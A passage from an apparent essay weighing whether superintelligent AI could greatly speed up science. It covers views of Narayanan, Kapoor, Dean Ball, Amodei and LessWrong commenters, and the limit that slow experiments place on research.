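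Narayanan and Kapoor now put most weight on this point. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use clinical trials as their example and ask how to make them faster instead of treating their length as fixed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will be the greater limit on its effects. None of the four theses in their November essay is about a ceiling on ability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

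Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, complains that many people who worry about AI safety assume a superintelligence could do anything and, when asked how, reply in effect that it would find a way because it is superintelligent. He accepts that AI could cause catastrophes but thinks it very unlikely to cause human extinction. Critics on the forum LessWrong answer that a machine can be dangerous without being all-powerful. Species have often driven others extinct without being much more intelligent. Ball is right that calling a machine superintelligent doesn't explain how it would do something. But this doesn't show that any particular feat is impossible for a superintelligence, so each has to be examined separately.

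Other LessWrong readers think Amodei concedes too much, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data. One argues that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so most experiments only save calculation. But the calculation can be impractical. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cell contains trillions of atoms, and the laws of physics don't specify which molecules evolution happened to put in it. Biologists will need experiments for a long time, though a better learner might need far fewer.

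Slow experiments therefore make the conversion ratio more important. Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments, each taking a year and each depending on the last. Thinking a thousand times faster would save almost no time. A learner that learned four times as much from each experiment might finish in five years. But if people are already near the optimality bound, any learner would need nearly 20 experiments, and most of Amodei's tenfold speed-up would have to come from running experiments faster or in parallel.

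High returns would not refute premise 3 either. An AI might find a cure by testing a billion molecules in simulation while learning no more from each test than a good chemist would.
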